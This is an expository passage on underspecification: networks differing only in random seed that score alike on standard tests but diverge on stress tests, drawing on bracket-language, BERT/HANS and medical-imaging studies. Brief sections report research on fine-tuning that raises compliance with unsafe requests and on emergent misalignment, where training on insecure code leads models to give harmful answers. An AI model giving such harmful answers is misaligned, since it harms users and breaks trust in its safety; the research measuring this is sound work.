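If all the runs give the same answers on the stress tests, the training data may still contain a tie, because every run may have learned the same shortcut. Suppose a developer trains 20 networks and all of them follow the shortcut. Let p be the chance that a single run learns the intended rule. The chance that none of the 20 does is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

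The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 14%. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 runs with no exceptions, and getting it below 1% takes 299. The same calculation applies if all 20 runs follow the intended rule, so the next run could still have up to a 14% chance of learning the shortcut. Stress-testing the network that will be deployed is therefore safer than relying on earlier runs.

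The bound also applies only to the pipeline used. The one-layer bracket networks never learned nesting, but some two-layer networks came close with the same training data. Training one-layer networks from more seeds would probably never have shown that the data were compatible with nesting.

The data can contain a tie even if p is zero, because a tie depends on how well the two rules fit the data, not on how often networks learn them. When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour, which their networks had favoured over equally accurate cues, the networks relied mainly on size, which shows that they could use another cue.

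Scimeca and colleagues also trained networks to follow the less popular cues, using images in which only the chosen cue predicted the label. A network that learns such a cue perfectly also classifies all the original training images correctly. Developers could use this approach for a real task by training a second network with distinguishing examples added and checking its accuracy on the original held-out data. If it follows the intended rule and scores as well as the ordinary networks, the original data contain a tie or near-tie. If it scores clearly worse, the shortcut may be more accurate on the training distribution, or the second network may have trained badly. This method needs more labelled distinguishing examples than a stress test does, because there must be enough to teach the intended rule.

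Agreement between models can also mislead developers who treat it as a sign that an answer is correct. Eisenstein and colleagues show a long reply that failed to answer the question. Every reward model in a group gave it a high score, so averaging the scores could not correct the error.

### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

Another approach is to look inside the network. Li and colleagues tested whether attention patterns on ordinary bracket strings could predict how a network would treat strings like `))((`. They looked for attention heads that tracked violations, which are positions where more brackets have closed than opened so far. In `())(((`, for example, the third symbol is a violation. Both rules reject this string because its counts are unequal, but only the nesting rule depends on where violations occur. A head that tracks them therefore suggests that the network has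 learned something about nesting.

A head counted as tracking violations on a string if it gave every violation more attention than any other position, or every violation less. It had to do this on at least 80% of the held-out strings that contained both violations and other positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the separating strings, which means they were closer to nesting than to counting. But only 68% of the networks that scored above 50% had such a head, so the method missed the rest.

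Li and colleagues then compared several ways of predicting which networks belonged to the nesting cluster. The table shows how often each method correctly ranked a network from the cluster above one from outside it, with chance at 50%.

| Information used | New networks, familiar settings | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 95% | 54% |
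| Presence of a violation-tracking head | 85% | 73% |
| Five general attention statistics | 88% | 75% |

Attention was a more useful predictor than the training settings for new combinations, but it was far from reliable. General statistics, such as the largest attention weight, did slightly better than the head Li and colleagues chose for its connection to nesting, so a predictor can be useful without having an obvious interpretation.

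The results were weaker for the networks that form English questions. The clue was a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary just before the network wrote the question. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% mostly followed the correct rule, and the head was present in 85% of all the networks that did. These figures imply that about 67% of all 79 networks mostly followed the correct rule, so finding the head raised the probability that a network did so only from 67% to 76%.

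An attention head whose presence predicts that a network follows a rule does not necessarily help the network follow it. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head in the bracket networks to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. In networks with heads that attended to violations on the separating strings, this lowered the nesting score, as expected if those heads helped detect bad nesting. Other heads, which the researchers call sign-matching, attend to violations only if the string ends in one. The separating strings all end with equal counts, so these heads attended to positions without violations. Making their attention uniform led the networks to follow nesting more closely, even though networks with these heads had also been more likely to follow nesting before the change.

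Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. The finding depends on classifying heads by their behaviour on those strings. When the researchers classified the heads on ordinary strings instead, removing either type tended to lower the nesting score, perhaps because a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to attending to violations on the separating strings. In the English task, removing the predictive heads changed the score by less than one percentage point on average.

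Testing a head's importance on ordinary data could therefore mislead. Evening out attention reduced accuracy on ordinary bracket strings by only 0.6 points on average, and the size of the drop was only weakly related to the effect on separating strings. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) likewise calls detecting generalisation failures from a model's internals a significant challenge.

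This method requires access to the network's internals, plus either an idea of what a network following the intended rule would represent or a set of similar networks whose rules are already known. Li and colleagues had hundreds of small networks and could score each one on separating strings. A tester who has such strings for a new network can test it on them directly, so attention patterns would be most useful when separating strings are available for earlier networks but not for the new one.

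## Fine-tuned language models that differ only in random seed

The bracket and question-forming networks learned from artificial data that researchers had designed so that a shortcut and the intended rule fit equally well. The best-known evidence from ordinary text concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Developers first pretrain a model like BERT on a large body of text, from which it learns general patterns, and then fine-tune its weights on labelled examples of one task. BERT is small and outdated by current standards, so the experiments on it are mainly of historical interest. They showed that two models can get the same score on a standard benchmark and still treat simple sentences in opposite ways.

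The task was natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. MNLI, a widely used dataset for this task, has 392,702 training examples from several genres of text.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI relied on lexical overlap, a shortcut that treats any hypothesis made up of words from the premise as entailed. A model using this shortcut would correctly predict that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but would wrongly predict that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails it too.

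They built a stress test called HANS to check this. It has 30 types of sentence pair, with 1,000 examples of each, and every hypothesis uses only words from its premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the types, so a model that always relies on overlap scores 100% on those and 0% on the rest. HANS also covers two narrower shortcuts: accepting any hypothesis that is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and accepting any that is a complete grammatical unit within it.

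### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen fine-tuned BERT once on MNLI, and it scored 0% on pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. One run is not enough to tell whether this fine-tuning always produces a model that fails on such pairs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) repeated the fine-tuning 100 times. Every run used the same pretrained weights and training set. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the classifier, a small final layer that turns BERT's output into one of MNLI's three labels.

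On MNLI's development set, which serves here as held-out data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, a pair of models agreed on the label for 93.1% of the examples. Of the 9,815 examples, every model got 6,526 right, and every model got 526 wrong.

They differed much more on HANS. The table shows their accuracy on the five types of pair where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer and neither of the narrower shortcuts applies.

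| Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
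| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The earlier single run had scored below the mean on all five types. It was an unlucky draw, though not an extreme one.

Test-set noise can't explain the spread. With 1,000 examples of each type, this noise would have a standard deviation of at most about 1.6 percentage points, but the standard deviation across runs was 17 points for subject-object swaps.

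A model could also do well on these non-entailed pairs just by answering "entailment" less often. The results show some sign of this, because runs that scored higher on the non-entailed pairs tended to score lower on the entailed ones. But all 100 models scored between 93% and 98% on the entailed pairs of the overlap type, while their scores on the non-entailed pairs ranged from 5% to 55%. The best models must therefore have distinguished between the two kinds of pair to some extent.

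Some results did not depend on the seed. No run scored above 4% on the passive sentences in the last row, so every model made nearly the same mistake there. Humans find the test harder than MNLI but, unlike the models, do about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found that online workers averaged 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the others, while three linguists averaged 97% overall.

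### How close is the tie?

The overlap shortcut fits MNLI slightly less well than the intended rule, because some training examples contradict it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted 2,158 training pairs that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In all other pairs, more than 99% of the dataset, the hypothesis has at least one word that isn't in the premise, so the strict form of the shortcut doesn't apply.

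In 133 of the 261 contradicting pairs, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second shortcut, that a negation found only in the premise means contradiction, and still use overlap everywhere else. The other 128 pairs, roughly one in 3,000, are clearer evidence against the overlap shortcut.

A strict overlap rule would therefore lower a model's accuracy on MNLI by at most about 0.07 percentage points, or six or seven examples in the development set. By this measure, the overlap rule fits MNLI almost as well as the intended rule. The 100 models' scores spanned 1.2 points, so a difference of this size would be too small to notice.

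For an ideal Bayesian learner choosing between the two bracket rules, four clean counterexamples were enough to outweigh prior odds of a million to one. MNLI has at least 128 counterexamples, and training went through them three times, yet most of the BERT models still relied heavily on overlap. One likely reason is that BERT could learn rules other than the shortcut and the intended rule. A network can memorise 128 exceptions, or find another cue that covers them, without changing how it treats overlapping sentences in general. The rule "use overlap, apart from these exceptions" fits the training set as well as the intended rule does.

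The two ways of treating word order nearly tie in score, but word order is only a small part of the task, and the models make similar mistakes elsewhere. Human workers score about 92% on MNLI, well above BERT's 84%, so a model that followed the intended rule on every kind of sentence would score clearly higher than BERT.

The most direct evidence for this comes from adding training examples that distinguish the shortcut from the intended rule. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 pairs like those in HANS. The new model did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% for the original. A model can therefore avoid the shortcut on these pairs without losing accuracy on MNLI. The retrained model may have partly learned the templates that generated the test, so this result doesn't show that it learned English grammar.

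### Separate basins

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggested that the loss surface has many local minima which are equally attractive to BERT, so that the initial weights and the order of examples decide where a run ends up. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined that surface using the same 100 models. They took two models with weights θ_A and θ_B and measured the loss along the straight line between them:

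θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α between 0 and 1.

If both models lie in the same basin, the loss stays low all the way along. If a ridge separates them, the loss rises in between. The height of the barrier is the largest value of

L(θ_α) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)].

Juneja and colleagues measured the distance between two models as the highest barrier on any part of the line connecting them. They computed it from the loss on MNLI alone, without HANS. Grouping the models by this distance produced one group of 88 and another of 12.

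| | Larger group (88) | Smaller group (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Mean accuracy on HANS pairs where overlap fails | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The smaller group relied almost entirely on which words appeared, regardless of their order. The larger group was more sensitive to grammatical structure, but it did not follow the intended rule either. Its models were wrong on most of these pairs, and they tended to do worse than the smaller group when the hypothesis was a complete clause of the premise. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept". A model has to recognise the clause to make that mistake, so the barrier mostly separates models with different shortcuts.

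The half-point gap on MNLI complicates the idea of a near tie. It amounts to about 49 development examples, many more than the six or seven that contradict the strict overlap rule. The smaller group must have been worse on other examples too, perhaps because its models also gave too much weight to overlap when most but not all of the words matched. A developer who kept the run with the best MNLI score would have avoided all 12 of these models. But HANS accuracy still had a standard deviation of 11 points within the larger group, so this would not have guaranteed a good result. (The gap itself is a little uncertain, because Juneja and colleagues used the same MNLI examples to form the groups and to compare their accuracy.)

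The basins are also connected. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between the two groups along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant. Some models along these paths did worse on HANS than the models at either end. These solutions therefore belong to one connected low-loss region, so calling them "many local minima" is not quite accurate. Gradient descent tends to end up in particular parts of that region.

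How steeply the loss rises around a model predicted its HANS score poorly, while the model's group predicted it much better. Steepness differs from the local learning coefficient (λ), and nobody has shown that the overlap solutions in BERT have a lower λ, so the Bayesian account of ties remains untested here.

The initial weights and data order can have a lasting effect. Juneja and colleagues trained a second set of 100 BERT models to recognise duplicate questions. Late in training, some models near the edge of the smaller group moved towards the larger one, but those near the centre of the smaller group moved further in, and more training would not have brought them into the larger group.

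This pattern may be specific to BERT. RoBERTa, a model with the same architecture but longer pretraining, did better on the overlap pairs and showed no clear groups.

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for where in the network the models diverge. From the 100 models, they took the ten that scored best on the overlap pairs and the ten that scored worst, and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. Joining two models from the same group barely affected MNLI accuracy, wherever they made the join. Joining models from different groups did little damage when the join was in the first three quarters of the network, but accuracy dropped a lot when it was later. A statistical comparison of the models' internal activations also placed the difference in the later layers.

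This suggests that good and bad models process a sentence in much the same way until late in the network, then use the result differently. It agrees with earlier evidence that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects before any fine-tuning. However, all 100 models started from the same pretrained weights, which may be why their early layers match. Brown and colleagues also compared only the extremes, so their result may not apply to the many models in between.

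### What the pretraining seed adds

McCoy, Min and Linzen never varied the pretraining, so their experiment probably understated how much BERT models can differ. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT, with 340 million weights, from five different seeds, then fine-tuned each network on MNLI 20 times.

All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI's standard test, but their HANS scores again varied widely. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27. As with the image classifiers, noise in the MNLI scores may have hidden part of any real correlation.

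To compare the influence of the two seeds, D'Amour and colleagues reported F statistics, which set the variation between pretraining seeds against the variation within them. F would be about 1 if the pretraining seed had no effect. For HANS it was 4.95. With 20 fine-tunings per pretrained network, the share of the variance due to the pretraining seed is roughly

(F − 1)/(F − 1 + 20) = 3.95/23.95 ≈ 16%.

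Most of the variation on HANS thus came from fine-tuning. On a test with misspelled words, F was 25.1, which implies that about 55% of the variation came from pretraining. Five pretraining seeds are too few to measure these shares precisely, but the pretraining seed clearly matters more for some behaviours than for others.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested for gender stereotypes. They fine-tuned each of the five networks 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. They then checked whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for many professions. For each model, they correlated this preference with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States.

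The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, although they were about equally good at the rating task. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier study of quite different types of pronoun-resolving model had found values between 0.31 and 0.55, so changing the seed produced almost as much variation as changing the type of model.

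Accuracy was only weakly related to these correlations, so models did not need strong gender associations to perform well. Models from the same pretraining run resembled one another, especially on the pronoun task.

A much larger experiment found that the pretraining seed can matter more than the fine-tuning seed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified each city by a number and never gave its coordinates, so a network could learn the map only from the relations.

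In fine-tuning, the networks learned the new task of giving the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. The four cities in each training example were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The test examples mixed cities from the two regions. A network that had built one consistent map could apply the same method to these examples.

The networks' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 networks reached 30%. Median accuracy on new examples of the familiar kind was 89%, and networks that failed on the mixed examples did as well here as those that succeeded. The 27 networks with the lowest pretraining loss included only two of the 15 that reached 30%, so low loss did little to identify the best networks.

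Yang and Park then fine-tuned seven of the pretrained networks, each with 14 different seeds. The fine-tuning seed made little difference to the strong and weak networks but mattered for those in between.

They also traced the cause to the networks' internal representations of the cities. They trained two weak networks on ordinary pretraining text to reproduce the internal activations of one of the best networks. After fine-tuning, the weak networks scored 28% and 27% on the mixed examples. Training them to imitate the strong network's outputs instead left them at about 7%. In a version of the experiment with Pythia, a family of public language models, copying the later layers from a strong pretraining run raised a weaker model's score on two-step questions from 26% to 40%.

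The two seeds may matter to different degrees because the tasks depend on pretraining in different ways. BERT already had the grammatical information it needed for HANS, and fine-tuning determined whether it used that information. Many of the city networks seem never to have built a usable shared map, and changing the order of the fine-tuning examples could not easily make up for that. This is a guess, since nobody has run the two experiments on the same model.

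### Newer and larger models

In a more recent example, Ginjala and colleagues used six seeds to adapt a speech-recognition model, a 2-billion-parameter language model with an audio input. The gap between the highest and lowest error rates across seeds was 0.04 percentage points on audiobooks and 8.57 on Common Voice. With an 8-billion-parameter version and three seeds, the gaps were 0.06 and 2.66 points. Three seeds will usually give a smaller gap than six, so the smaller gap on Common Voice isn't evidence that the larger model was more stable.

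Ginjala and colleagues were mainly interested in fairness between groups of speakers. They measured the gap between the highest and lowest error rates among ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate. They compared the seed's effect on this gap with the effect of compressing the audio, which reduces how much detail reaches the language model. In nine runs that combined three seeds with three levels of compression, the seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the gap and compression for 8%.

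That figure is not typical. The researchers had decided in advance to focus on the ethnicity gap only if the seed's effect on it proved large. Compression accounted for around 90% of the variation in the gaps between genders and between age groups.

More varied training data reduced the seed's influence. With 460 hours of clean recordings, the seed caused more variation than compression on 23 of 30 fairness measures. That number fell to six after the researchers added 500 hours of more difficult recordings. In contrast, going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings increased the variation between seeds by 37%, and training on the 460 hours three times instead of once increased it by another 20% on the main measure. These results would be expected if several rules fit the clean recordings equally well, but a smaller experiment designed to separate the effects of variety and quantity was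 inconclusive.

Turning off dropout (the random disabling of units) left 78% of the spread between seeds on the main measure, so the seed probably affected the results mostly through the order of the training data.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied safety in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two collections of harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination, and then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. With every seed, fine-tuning made both models comply more often, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, a Llama model's compliance rate ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds.

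Part of that nine-point range is noise, because the models chose their words partly at random. If each response were an independent draw with a 78% chance of compliance, five evaluations of one model would typically span almost five points. Fraser and colleagues also picked out this range as the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length, so it is only modest evidence of a real difference between seeds. But they still saw some variation with random word choice turned off, and only the seed could have caused that.

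The training data included no safety-related questions, so they did not directly constrain how a model should answer an unsafe request. Underspecification is therefore a natural explanation, but establishing it would also require evidence that the five models performed equally well on held-out instructions.

The best evidence for much larger models concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code leads a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters, using two seeds for each, and compared every model with a copy trained on secure code. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three did so with only one seed.

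We can't infer that the seed decided whether those three became misaligned. On a ten-point scale, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points lower on alignment than its secure-code counterpart with one seed and 2.06 points lower with the other. Only the second difference was statistically significant, but both were in the same direction. Two seeds are too few to tell reliably how much of the gap between 0.99 and 2.06 is noise.

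The seed may also have affected when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein tested the models at intervals during the 40 training steps. One run of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed no significant misalignment until after step 24, while the other showed it after step 12. Two runs that would eventually behave alike can therefore look different if training stops after only one has changed, as happened with some of the networks that learned to form questions.

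Few researchers can afford to repeat the 100-run BERT experiment on a current model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which compared three fine-tuning seeds in a study of cognitive biases, notes that such comparisons are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on 13 fine-tuning datasets but trained each of the 104 combinations only once. Its error bars cover variation in the test data but not between training runs. If two of those models become misaligned to different degrees, the cause may be the models themselves or the seed.

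## Medical imaging and clinical prediction

Medical models are often small enough to retrain several times, and hospitals provide natural stress tests because their equipment, patients and routines differ. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* includes four medical case studies, on photographs of eyes, photographs of skin, hospital records and genetic data.

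### Cameras and skin types

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. A model that detects it from photographs of the eye would be most useful where specialists are scarce, but clinics there may use types of camera not represented in its training data. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned such a model ten times on images from the United States and India, changing only the random initial weights at that stage. They then tested all ten versions on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

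Each model's score was its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ten models' AUCs varied more on images from the unseen camera than on the standard test (p = 0.007).

That p-value probably overstates the evidence. The unseen-camera test had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, so test-set noise alone would make its spread about √(3,712/287) ≈ 3.6 times as large. The researchers' test allows for uncertainty in the two spreads but does not seem to remove this expected difference. By a rough calculation, ten equally good models with independent errors would give a test statistic of about 2, compared with the observed 2.47.

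The calibration results are more convincing. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the images it gives a 30% risk show the disease. Two of the ten models had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that refers patients above a fixed risk would therefore refer different numbers of people depending on the seed. However, this compares only one pair of models, so we can't tell how common such differences are.

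D'Amour and colleagues again trained ten models, this time to identify skin conditions, and compared their accuracy by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). The models differed more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall. To see whether small group sizes explained this, they used a permutation test, shuffling the skin-type labels among the test images.

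| Skin type | Test images | Share of shuffles with at least as much variation |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 29% |
| III | 2,619 | 54% |
| IV | 798 | 3% |
| V | 109 | 42% |

The variation for type II is consistent with noise, and only the variation for type IV looks systematic. The evidence for type IV is still weak, because at least one of four independent tests would give a p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time by chance. D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

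If the type IV result is real, it suggests something like an equal-error tie, because these images came from the ordinary test set. More test images of type IV skin could show whether the result is real, without any new kind of data.

### Kidney injury and the timing of blood tests

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors diagnose from a rise in blood creatinine. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts it up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 recurrent networks, using five random seeds for each of three designs. On the standard test, the networks scored from 34.6 to 36.6 out of 100 on a measure that is higher when a model catches more real cases with fewer false alarms.

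The records reflect hospital routines as well as patients' health. Most creatinine tests happen before noon, as part of a routine panel. A test later in the day often means staff are watching the patient closely. Kidney injury is about equally common at all hours, but among patients with a creatinine test, its rate was 5.4% between 6 a.m. and noon and 9.2% between 6 p.m. and midnight. The time of a test is therefore a clue to what staff already suspect, and it could stop predicting kidney injury in a hospital with different routines.

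D'Amour and colleagues tested how much the networks relied on such clues by shifting the recorded times, and then by also removing blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. The table shows the average score for each design over the four six-hour periods of the day.

| Network design | Original records | Times shifted and tests removed |
|---|---|---|
| SRU | 35.6 | 33.7 |
| UGRNN | 35.6 | 34.3 |
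| LSTM | 36.4 | 35.0 |

The SRU and UGRNN networks did equally well on the original records, but the SRUs' performance fell noticeably more when the clues changed. Within each period, the gap between the best and worst of the 15 networks grew from about 1.2 points to between 1.6 and 2.0. Most of this gap came from differences in design, as seeds of the same design differed by only 0.45 to 0.69 points overall with both changes.

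The seed had a clearer effect on decisions about individual patients. D'Amour and colleagues compared two LSTMs that differed only in seed. When the researchers moved early-morning measurements to the afternoon and removed the extra tests, one network withdrew 1,400 alerts and raised 394 new ones, while the other withdrew 1,206 and raised 764. Only 423 of the withdrawn alerts and 103 of the new ones were common to both networks. The changes were rare, affecting about 0.5% to 0.6% of roughly 333,000 measurements for each network, but they mostly involved different patients.

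(Neither change removes only a shortcut. Kidney function varies somewhat over the day, and the deleted tests contain real information about the patient. Some loss of accuracy would be reasonable even for a model that ignored hospital routines.)

To test whether the timing clue improves accuracy, the researchers trained a network without the recorded time of day. It scored 36.8, slightly above the range of the other 15, so a model doesn't need that input to do well on the standard test. We would expect this result if the shortcut and the intended rule were tied or nearly tied.

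But the new network may still have used timing. D'Amour and colleagues correctly recovered the time of day from its internal activations in 85% of cases. Other entries in the record, such as which tests the staff had ordered, also contained this information. Deleting one input can therefore leave the shortcut in place, and nobody has shown how well a network with no access to hospital routines would score.

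### Genetic variants that travel together

A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. D'Amour and colleagues built scores for eye pressure, a risk factor for glaucoma. They found 4,054 variants associated with eye pressure in UK Biobank, a large health study, and sorted them into 129 clusters of closely correlated variants.

The correlations arise because people tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. If one variant affects eye pressure and its neighbour does not, both will still predict eye pressure in a population where they usually occur together. Geneticists therefore often keep only one variant per cluster, without knowing whether it is the one that affects the trait.

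A non-causal genetic variant can predict a trait almost as well as a causal variant it is strongly correlated with. Suppose the causal variant changes the trait by b and its non-causal neighbour has correlation r with it, with both variants scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Using the causal variant reduces the squared prediction error by b². Using the neighbour instead gives it a weight of br and reduces the error by b²r². If r = 0.95, the neighbour provides 90% of the benefit. Each variant explains only a tiny part of the trait, so losing a tenth of its contribution is hard to notice.

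In another population the two variants may have a different correlation, s. If the weight stays the same, the neighbour now reduces the error by

b²(2rs − r²).

With r = 0.95 and s = 0.7, the neighbour provides 43% of the causal variant's benefit. With s = 0.4, its benefit is negative, so including it makes predictions worse than leaving it out. The causal variant would keep its full benefit if its effect were the same in both populations.

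D'Amour and colleagues made 1,000 genetic scores, each using one variant from every cluster. They fitted the scores to data from 82,309 people whom they classified as British by genetic similarity, then tested them on 9,662 other people in that group and 14,898 people outside it. The scores performed about equally well on the British test group, but their performance varied much more on the non-British group. The rank correlation between the scores' performance on the two groups was only 0.135 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.20).

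The usual software picks a variant to represent each cluster, using a fixed rule based on fit to the British data. These variants did slightly better than randomly chosen ones on the British test, but no better on the other group.

This is strong evidence that many nearly equivalent predictors exist, but it differs from the seed experiments because the researchers deliberately chose different variants. The standard software would return the same set every time, even though the data do not determine which set to use. The interval for the correlation reflects only which sets of variants the researchers drew, so it does not show how the result would change with other people in the test groups.

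### Markers in chest X-rays

Some medical shortcuts are more accurate than the intended rule on the training distribution. Surgical ink was probably one of these for melanoma. The evidence from chest X-rays is better because researchers have measured how much a shortcut can contribute.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. A network could identify an image's hospital more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image, based only on the hospital, gave an AUC of 0.861.

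A model trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Identifying the hospital doesn't help when all the images come from the same one, so the high combined score came largely from telling the hospitals apart. On images from Indiana University, the model's AUC was 0.815.

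Zech and colleagues then tested this by choosing training patients so that pneumonia was either equally common in both hospitals or about ten times as common in one of them, while keeping the overall rate at 5%. With rates of 9% and 1%, for example, a rule that uses only the hospital has an AUC of about 0.71. With equal rates its AUC is 0.5, so the hospital no longer helps predict pneumonia. Models trained with unequal rates did better on new images from the same mixture, but not on images from Indiana. This was a structural failure because the hospital marker improved held-out accuracy.

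COVID-19 detection is a more extreme case. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced a common way of building datasets, in which all the positive X-rays come from one source and all the negatives from another. The 408 positive images came mostly from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. The researchers call this worst-case confounding, and Janizek told the Allen School (2021) that it lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

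The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. To find out which features the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body between positive and negative images. This changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders to the top edge of an image, where they typically appeared in the source of the positive images, also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

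The lungs and the letters both indicated the disease, but they would be equally predictive only if every case showed in the lungs, and infected people can have normal X-rays. Suppose signs in the lungs were visible in 80% of the positive images and none of the negative ones. A rule based on those signs would have an AUC of 0.9, while a rule that recognised the source would have an AUC of 1. The shortcut would predict better than the intended rule, so this too would be a structural failure.

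A model that missed 20% of the 408 positive images would lose only 0.07 percentage points of accuracy on the whole collection. The positive images may also have shown clearer signs than usual, because authors tend to publish clear examples. Nobody measured how well a model that used only the lungs would have done on these data, so the evidence supports nothing stronger than "probably structural".

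DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the poor results in Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem, and so did networks tested with stricter labels, which counted a case as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of models because randomness in training can produce different models from the same instructions.

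A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for shortcuts in the datasets instead of in trained models. It used networks that each detect a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a detector can separate COVID-19 images from the others, a model could use that property as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast each separated the images in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but neither did so in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. The method can't find shortcuts based on properties that nobody thought to test. It also can't show that a shortcut predicts better than the intended rule, though the detector's AUC can be compared with that of a model known to use the lungs.

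### Different seeds at new hospitals

More recent work has repeated the comparison between seeds on patients from elsewhere. In *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit*, Kaşkaya and Şen (2026) studied two systems for outlining gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on MRI scans. One uses a detector to draw a box around the tumour and a second network to trace its outline, while the other needs no box. They scored both by the Dice coefficient, which is 1 if the predicted and true outlines match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap.

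For the tumour core, which excludes the surrounding swelling, they trained each system with three seeds. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest average Dice.

| Scans | Patients | With box | Without box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training data | 24 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| Spanish hospital | 39 | 0.003 | 0.026 |
| Nigerian imaging centres | 95 | 0.058 | 0.019 |

The three box detectors had detection scores within 0.01 of one another, but which system looked better on the Nigerian scans depended on the seed. The box-based system did worse than its competitor with one seed, about the same with another and better with the third. A small test set is unlikely to explain this, since the Nigerian group was the largest. But some patients in that group had very poor results, which adds noise, and three seeds give only a rough idea of how much results vary between seeds.

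Results varied least across seeds in Spain for the box-based system but most there for the other system, so they don't support a simple rule that seeds matter more the further the test data are from the training data. For whole tumours, a second detector seed changed the estimated cost of using the detector by at most 0.016, far less than the gap of about 0.13 between the two systems on the Nigerian scans.

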